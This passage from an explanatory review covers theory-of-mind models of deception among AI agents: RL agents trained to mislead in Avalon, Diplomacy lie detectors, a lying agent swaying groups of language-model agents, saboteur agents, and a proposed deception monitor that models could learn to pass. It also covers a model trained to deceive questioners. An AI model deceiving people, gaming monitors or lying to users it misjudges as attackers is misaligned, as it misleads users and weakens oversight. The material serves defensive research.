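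Errors can build up as the agent looks further ahead. If its estimates of the log-probabilities are off by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, the total error in the estimated belief after $k$ steps is at most $2k\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.2 after one step and 1 after five, out of a largest possible error of 2.

Sane and colleagues compared the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and with an older method that rewards the agent for misleading others at every step. The clearest gain was in Avalon, a game with two spies and three loyal players. The new method won 56 per cent of its games when it looked one step ahead and estimated separately what each observer could see, compared with 34 per cent for PPO and 24 per cent for the older method.

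In Rescue-the-General, where six players see only a small part of a map, the best version won 20.5 per cent of its games and PPO won 10.1 per cent. The first figure had a standard error of 13.8 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance. The best result in a coin-collecting game may also be due to chance. The opponents trained alongside the agent, and Sane and colleagues leave open whether what it learned would work against other opponents.

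### The size of problem within reach

Exact solutions are practical for problems about the size of the tiger game. Point-based methods have solved small problems at level 2 and, at level 1, a problem in which an aircraft searches a grid of 16 sectors. In the honeypot study, a level-1 agent with a factored model handled several thousand states in minutes. Trained networks can play games with five or six players and images as input, but Sane and colleagues' agents track only beliefs about roles and don't work out a full plan for each possible opponent.

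Nesting is therefore a tighter limit than the number of physical states. This matters for communication because a listener that suspects strategic lies is already at level 2, and one that counts on the speaker to fear its suspicion is at level 4. With ten models per level, the level-4 listener would have to solve about 10,000 POMDPs, each with messages added to its actions and observations.

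## Use in AI systems that communicate

An I-POMDP listener needs a list of possible speaker types and messages, and the probability that each type would send each message. A designer can write all of this down for the tiger game. But a deployed AI system receives ordinary sentences from people and other AI systems, and nobody can list those sentences in advance or calculate what each would be worth to every type of speaker. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to explicit models of theory of mind in general, and also objects to the computation that deeper nesting requires.

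A CIPOMDP listener computes the sincerity term in its belief update by solving the speaker's decision problem. A program can instead estimate this term with a large language model. It first prompts the model for what the speaker may believe and want, then for how likely a speaker with those beliefs and goals would be to say a given sentence. The estimate is based on how people usually talk and may not match this speaker's incentives.

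### Hypotheses in plain words

*Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Kim, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) describes thought-tracing, a method for following one person's thoughts through a text. The language model first divides the text into situations and actions and records what the person could perceive at each point. It then writes four hypotheses about what the person is thinking. These work like the particles in an interactive particle filter, except that each is a sentence or two long.

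After each action, the model rates how likely the action was under each hypothesis, on a six-step scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". For example, if Joe says it is 45 degrees while putting on shorts, the hypotheses might be that he is playing a prank, that he has misread his app, that he never feels the cold, and that he is dressing for the weather he just announced. Ratings of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 would give these hypotheses weights of 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05. When the weights become too unequal, the program resamples the hypotheses, as a particle filter does.

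At the next step, the model rewrites every hypothesis to reflect what has happened since. The list can therefore gain an explanation that it lacked at the start, which an I-POMDP prior cannot. But the arithmetic is looser than in an I-POMDP. In Kim and colleagues' update, the new weight depends only on the latest action and does not multiply the old weight, so earlier evidence survives only through resampling and the text that the model rereads.

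The method was tested on four sets of questions about what people in a text believe or want. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For the conversations, the score is the percentage in which the model answered every question correctly.

| Questions about | GPT-4o alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With thought-tracing | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
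| Reworded false-belief stories | 59.5 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 74.3 |
| Short narratives | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Conversations that people join and leave | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| A person searching a house | 56.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 |

Kim and colleagues report that thought-tracing improved every model on every benchmark, but in their results Llama 3.3's score on the house-search questions fell from 47 to 44 per cent when it used thought-tracing without step-by-step reasoning.

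They also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the reworded stories, GPT-4o lost 16.2 points when it no longer worked out what the person could perceive, but only 4.2 points when all the hypotheses kept equal weights. So most of the gain came from inferring what the other agent has observed, which is the role of $O_j$ in the I-POMDP update, and less came from the weighting, which is the more Bayesian part.

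The method characteristically errs when a person keeps passing an object while searching. The models tend to infer that the person is looking for that object, but a Bayesian observer would conclude the opposite, since someone who wanted it would have picked it up.

### Help, hindrance and honest mistakes

In *MuMA-ToM*, Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025) built their method directly on the I-POMDP. They generated 225 household scenes with two people, presented each as a mix of video and text, and wrote 900 questions with three possible answers each. In one scene, John asks Mary where the beer is, she tells him it is on the coffee table, and he finds it there. Mary may have been helping, or she may have wanted to mislead him but wrongly believed the beer was somewhere else.

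The scene has three unknowns: what Mary believes about the beer, whether she wants to help John, and what she thinks he wants. Since several combinations fit the same behaviour, each question fixes two of them and asks for the third. The method, LIMP, turns each possible answer into a hypothesis $H$ about all three. A language model then estimates how likely each of Mary's actions $a^t$ and utterances $u^t$ was, given $H$ and everything that had happened before:

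$$P(H\mid a,u)\propto P(H)\prod_{t}\pi(a^t\mid\text{past},H)\;\pi(u^t\mid\text{past},H)$$

Suppose Mary has just put a potato in the fridge and John is looking for one. If she wants to hinder him, she is unlikely to tell him it is there, so if she does tell him, it is less likely that she wants to hinder him.

| Percentage correct | Belief about the world | Goal towards the other person | Belief about the other's goal | All |
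|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 93.5 |
| LIMP | 93.4 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.9 | 43.9 | 46.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.9 | 39.6 | 44.4 | 50.6 |

These models and their absolute scores are now outdated. The comparison between the second and last rows remains more useful, because LIMP itself uses GPT-4o to estimate the likelihoods. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o a correct list of the actions in each scene, it still scored only 53.2 per cent, so better visual perception would not have closed the gap. They attribute this to language models being better at writing a lie for a speaker with a known belief and goal than at recognising one, and LIMP replaces the harder task with the easier one.

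LIMP leaves out part of the I-POMDP. It never calculates what Mary thinks John believes, but gives the language model the whole history and relies on the model to account for this. The question also supplies the three hypotheses, one of which is always right, and a deployed listener would not have that advantage.

### Comparing what a proposal is worth

A language model can misjudge a speaker's incentives, so another approach is to calculate them. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time. Its detector translates a message into the moves it proposes, then estimates how well each player would do, using the value function of CICERO, an AI system that plays Diplomacy at a human level.

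Let $\hat a_i$ be the move that the speaker $j$ asks the listener $i$ to make, and $\hat a_j$ the move that $j$ promises. Let $a_i$ be what $i$ would otherwise do and $a_j$ what $j$ might do instead of keeping the promise. The detector calculates three differences:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{bait}&=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j)\\
\text{switch}&=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j)\\
\text{edge}&=u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j)
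\end{aligned}$$

The bait is how much the listener would gain over its own plan by agreeing if the speaker kept the promise. The switch is how much less the listener would get if the speaker broke the promise instead of keeping it. The edge is how much the speaker would gain if the listener agreed and the speaker broke the promise. If agreeing is worth 0.40 to the listener when the promise is kept and 0.15 when it is broken, and the listener's own plan is worth 0.30, the bait is 0.10 and the switch is 0.25. A small classifier combines the three numbers with the wording of the message.

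Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from games in which the players had marked their own lies. Eighty of the messages were lies.

| Method | Share of flagged messages that were lies | Share of lies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A language model judges the message | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| A language model compares promised moves with predicted ones | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| The detector based on values | 0.950 | 0.238 |

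The first language-model judge was hardly better than flagging messages at random, which would have been right 8 per cent of the time. The judge was a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. The value-based detector flagged 20 messages, one of them wrongly.

The detector missed 61 lies. In 41 of those, the message contained no proposal that the program could translate into moves, so there was no bait to calculate. This is the case with a false excuse or a show of loyalty, for example. On a larger set of games that included CICERO as a player, the detector flagged 1.4 per cent of messages, and human reviewers agreed with 73 per cent of the flags.

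The detector raised one false alarm in the first test, when Germany made Russia an offer and kept its word although it could have gained by breaking it. The detector had found a motive for deception that Germany didn't act on. A CIPOMDP listener would have the same difficulty unless it separately estimated how much Germany cared about being believed later.

### What the other side thinks the system knows

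In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) used an I-POMDP to help a system avoid misunderstandings. In their experiment, a person taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins. For example, red cards might go in the first bin, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. The teacher placed one card at a time, and the learner replied with a statement about what it believed so far.

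Teachers tend to keep placing red and blue cards, which fit the rule, and forget the cards that would rule out shape or number. They may also interpret each reply as about the rule they have in mind. The learner in the main condition kept several models of the teacher, with different strengths of these biases, and used them to estimate what the teacher thought the learner knew. If this differed from what the learner did know, it said so. For example, it might say that the teacher seemed to want it to learn a rule about shape, but that a rule about fill was still possible.

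Callaghan and colleagues used the I-POMDP only to update beliefs, not to find the best plan, which avoids most of the computation. They analysed data from 30 people, each of whom taught three learners. The two comparison learners had no model of the teacher. One gave longer replies when the main learner would have, and the other gave them at random times.

After the longer replies, people chose more informative cards for the learner that modelled them than for either of the other learners. After short replies, they chose more informative cards for it only when compared with the learner with random timing. People rated its feedback more useful (3.62, compared with 3.14 for each of the others), but they were no more confident that they understood what it knew. Its sessions were not significantly shorter. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that people taught this learner better without realizing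 it.

### When one agent in a group lies

Groups of language-model agents now divide up work and pass their findings to one another, so one agent's false message can reach all the rest. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, measured this effect with 120 stories in which people move an object from place to place. Each of five agents saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. The agents exchanged testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted. Yan and colleagues ran every story twice with each of three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5), once with all agents honest and once with a key witness lying.

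Most of the other four agents voted for the true location in 72.5 per cent of the honest runs and in 14.2 per cent of the runs with a liar. In about half of the failures with a liar, they agreed on the false location, and in the rest they reached no agreement.

One story shows why the lie is effective. Lucas moves a turnip from a bottle to the pantry, where it stays, and Hannah sees him do it. Lucas reports this truthfully, but Hannah claims that the turnip was later moved back to the bottle. The two reports are compatible, so a listener whose prior contains only sincere speakers should accept both and conclude that the turnip is in the bottle. Other liars in the study misreported when they had seen or heard something, which also made the false location look like the later one. The other agents mentioned both witnesses about equally often, but came to endorse the liar's version in 70.7 per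 cent of their statements and the honest witness's version in 25.4 per cent.

False testimony also misled the other agents when the witness who gave it was absent from the discussion. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the key witness left before the discussion began. The remaining agents found the truth in 93 of the 120 stories when the witness left without saying anything, but in only 37 when it gave false testimony before leaving. The agents therefore usually had enough evidence to find the truth without this witness. Yan and colleagues kept the models' reasoning effort low or switched it off, which may have made the agents easier to deceive.

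In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which nobody lies but some agents have read a false passage. They used a language model to write 10,278 such passages and tested three open-weight models on questions about common sense, knowledge and morality. A relevant false passage reduced a single agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43.

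When one agent in three had read the passage, discussion was no better a defence than a majority vote among agents that never spoke to each other, because the two uninformed agents outvoted the third. Discussion helped only when most of the group had read the passage. It then recovered up to 0.24 more accuracy than voting, or 0.29 if the group had to reach consensus. Becker and colleagues recommend instructing agents to be sceptical as an easy first defence.

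### Trust in teams that learn to communicate

Some teams of agents exchange lists of numbers whose meaning they learned in training, so a listener can't check a message by reading it. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) showed that a self-interested agent with access to such a channel can learn to send messages that sabotage the team. Piazza and Behzadan's *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (2023) presents a defence in which each agent judges a sender by its actions before using its messages.

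The listener uses its own value function to find the best action in the situation the sender reports, then compares that action's value with the value of what the sender did. If a sender reports unexplored ground to the north and then goes south, the gap between the two values will probably exceed a threshold, and the listener counts the action as inconsistent. The listener's trust in each agent starts at 1 and rises or falls with that agent's record.

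In the test, three cooperative agents tried to cover as much of a grid as possible while a fourth, the saboteur, pursued its own interest. The action-based defence did about as well as a filter that had learned what normal messages look like. Piazza and Behzadan then trained the cooperative agents further with the saboteur present, which changed the messages they sent. The filter stopped working because honest messages no longer matched what it had learned, but the action-based defence was unaffected.

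It wrongly distrusted cooperative agents more often than it wrongly trusted the saboteur. The update rule may be part of the reason. An inconsistent action lowers trust by the share of inconsistent actions so far, multiplied by a learning rate. If the multiplier of 3.7 that Piazza and Behzadan report is this learning rate, an agent with half its actions inconsistent would lose 1.85 in trust, which is supposed to lie between 0 and 1.

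The defence also has limits that follow from its design. The listener must share the sender's policy or have access to it, so a cooperative agent that follows a different policy will look inconsistent. A liar that acts as its false report implies will pass, though it must give up part of its goal to do so. The test also can't distinguish a bad motive from bad information. *Deception and Deception Mitigation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Piazza, 2026) treats both misaligned objectives and incomplete awareness of the situation as sources of deceptive behaviour.

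### Choices for designers

A system should keep separate estimates of a speaker's honesty and competence. The agents that Becker and colleagues studied did damage without intending to deceive, and the right response to them is to correct the source, but a liar calls for a different response. Li and colleagues propose that agents store each belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source and its vulnerability to manipulation, though a single reliability score per source would merge honesty with competence.

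A score based on how often a speaker has been right could also reward a liar. Li and colleagues describe the game Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify the wolves hidden among the players. A wolf may truthfully accuse another wolf to gain the villagers' trust and use it later. The accusation would raise the wolf's score even though the wolf made it in order to deceive.

Systems should also record where a claim first came from. If five agents independently report the same thing and each is right 85 per cent of the time, a listener with no other information should believe it with probability 0.9998. If four of them are repeating the fifth, that probability should be only 0.85. A CIPOMDP listener avoids this double counting by tracking what each speaker has heard, but language-model agents don't do so reliably. By the last round of the study by Yan and colleagues, agents that relied only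 on the false testimony were repeating it at an average of 2.66 steps from its source, compared with 1.33 steps for the true testimony.

Li and colleagues therefore propose that agents discount agreement unless it comes from independent sources, rests on evidence, shows no sign of coordination and extends beyond one cluster of agents. A prototype of their safeguards cut the share of unsafe outcomes from 67.9 to 8.2 per cent on 1,013 cases of deception that combined images and text, and blocked 1 per cent of harmless cases. It also cut the success rate of 400 attacks through tools and memory from 6.5 per cent to zero. Neither test involved a group that manufactures agreement, so the hardest part of the proposal is still untested.

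Independent evidence is more useful than additional opinions. Yan and colleagues added three observers to the discussion who had seen none of the moves. Majorities for a wrong answer fell by 90 per cent, but majorities for the right one fell too, because the observers mostly replaced wrong answers with uncertainty. The observers were cautious but could not find out where the turnip was, whereas an agent that could open the pantry would have settled the question.

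The observers' uncertainty is still useful as a fallback. When no model of the speaker fits, a system can decline to answer, or pause and ask a person, before it takes an action it can't undo. Similarly, Wongkamjan and colleagues intend their detector to interrupt a player who is about to accept a suspicious offer, then let the player decide. A false alarm would only briefly delay the player, whereas the grim trigger in the ℵ-IPOMDP ends cooperation permanently.

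### An ℵ-type monitor for language models

*Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024), an earlier version of the ℵ-IPOMDP paper, suggests the mechanism as a possible blueprint for systems that stop AI from deceiving people or other AI. A monitor based on it would test whether a language model's output is typical of any known kind of honest speaker, and switch to a safe policy if it is not. Building one would require replacing several parts of the mechanism.

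The compression test would mostly measure variety of wording if applied to text, and a language model can easily vary its wording while repeating the same false claim. A monitor would have to extract the claims first and test those. The reward test is hard to apply to medical or financial advice because the person who takes it may learn only years later whether it was good. In Diplomacy, a value function can estimate the outcome before the move, but few conversations have such a function.

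Permanently excluding a type after one failure, as Alon and colleagues do, would also cause trouble. A language model may behave quite differently after its instructions change, so the monitor's list of possible types would soon be wrong.

False alarms may be the greatest obstacle. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is deceptive, and that a monitor flags 90 per cent of the deceptive ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged conversations would be deceptive, even though this false-alarm rate is far lower than the one Alon and colleagues found in simulations at strict settings. Such a monitor could choose which conversations a person should review, but it should not cut anyone off by itself.

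The deterrent would also be weaker, because a language model may not know what the monitor tests. If the model knows, or if developers train it against the monitor, it can learn to pass the tests, as the simulated senders did.

### Defenders and manipulators

*A ToM Inspired Agenda for AI Safety Research*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that better theory of mind would make groups of AI agents safer. It argues that a defender only has to spot patterns that indicate hostile intent, while a manipulator has to sustain a deception and adapt it as the conversation goes on. If the manipulator's task is harder, an equal improvement on both sides should favour the defender. The post acknowledges that attackers could use the same skill and calls for experiments to test the asymmetry.

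*Playing Along* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which an attacker tries to get private information out of a defender and may already know part of it. For example, the attacker may know that Diana works in the operations division and want to find out her team. The defender succeeds if the attacker leaves satisfied with a false answer, so it must avoid any lie the attacker could catch, without knowing how much the attacker knows.

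They trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, with rewards for fooling the attacker, for correctly estimating what the attacker knew at the start, or for both. The table shows how often the defender succeeded when the attacker had some prior knowledge, and how often it estimated the attacker's knowledge correctly across all scenarios.

| Defender | Attacker fooled (%) | Estimate correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
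| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 13.2 | 36.0 |
| Rewarded for fooling | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| Rewarded for correct estimates | 40.6 | 53.3 |
| Rewarded for both | 42.4 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, untrained | 34.4 | 48.9 |

The third row is the most relevant to the dispute. Xiao and colleagues rewarded this model only for understanding the other party, and it became three times as good at deceiving that party. The model had instructions to mislead, so the result doesn't show that better understanding makes a model deceive without being told to. But it suggests that developers can't improve a model's understanding of others without also improving its ability to manipulate them.

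The "defender" in this experiment lies to an "attacker" that is trying to find out the truth. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that someone could reverse the roles and train a model to mislead honest users in the same way. The attacker's results indicate how well suspicion protects a listener. When Xiao and colleagues told the attacker to pretend to know more than it did, Gemini 3 Pro's success at fooling it fell from 34.4 to 20.8 per cent. However, the success rate of the model rewarded only for fooling rose from 34.4 to 45.8 per cent, contrary to their statement that stronger attackers consistently reduced the fooling rate.

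The argument for an asymmetry also leaves out the harm from false alarms. A manipulator needs to succeed with only one listener, while a defender has to judge every message and still cooperate with honest speakers. The Diplomacy detector was nearly always right when it flagged a lie, but it missed three lies in four. Better theory of mind seems to help whichever side has it, whereas access to evidence that the speaker can't control helps only the listener.

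Misleading an attacker may not be the best way to protect a secret. A defender that refused to answer scored close to zero in this task because it fooled almost nobody, but refusing could still have kept Diana's team private. Xiao and colleagues also assume that the other party is always an attacker. A deployed system would have to judge this itself, and whenever it mistook an honest user for an attacker, it would lie to that user.
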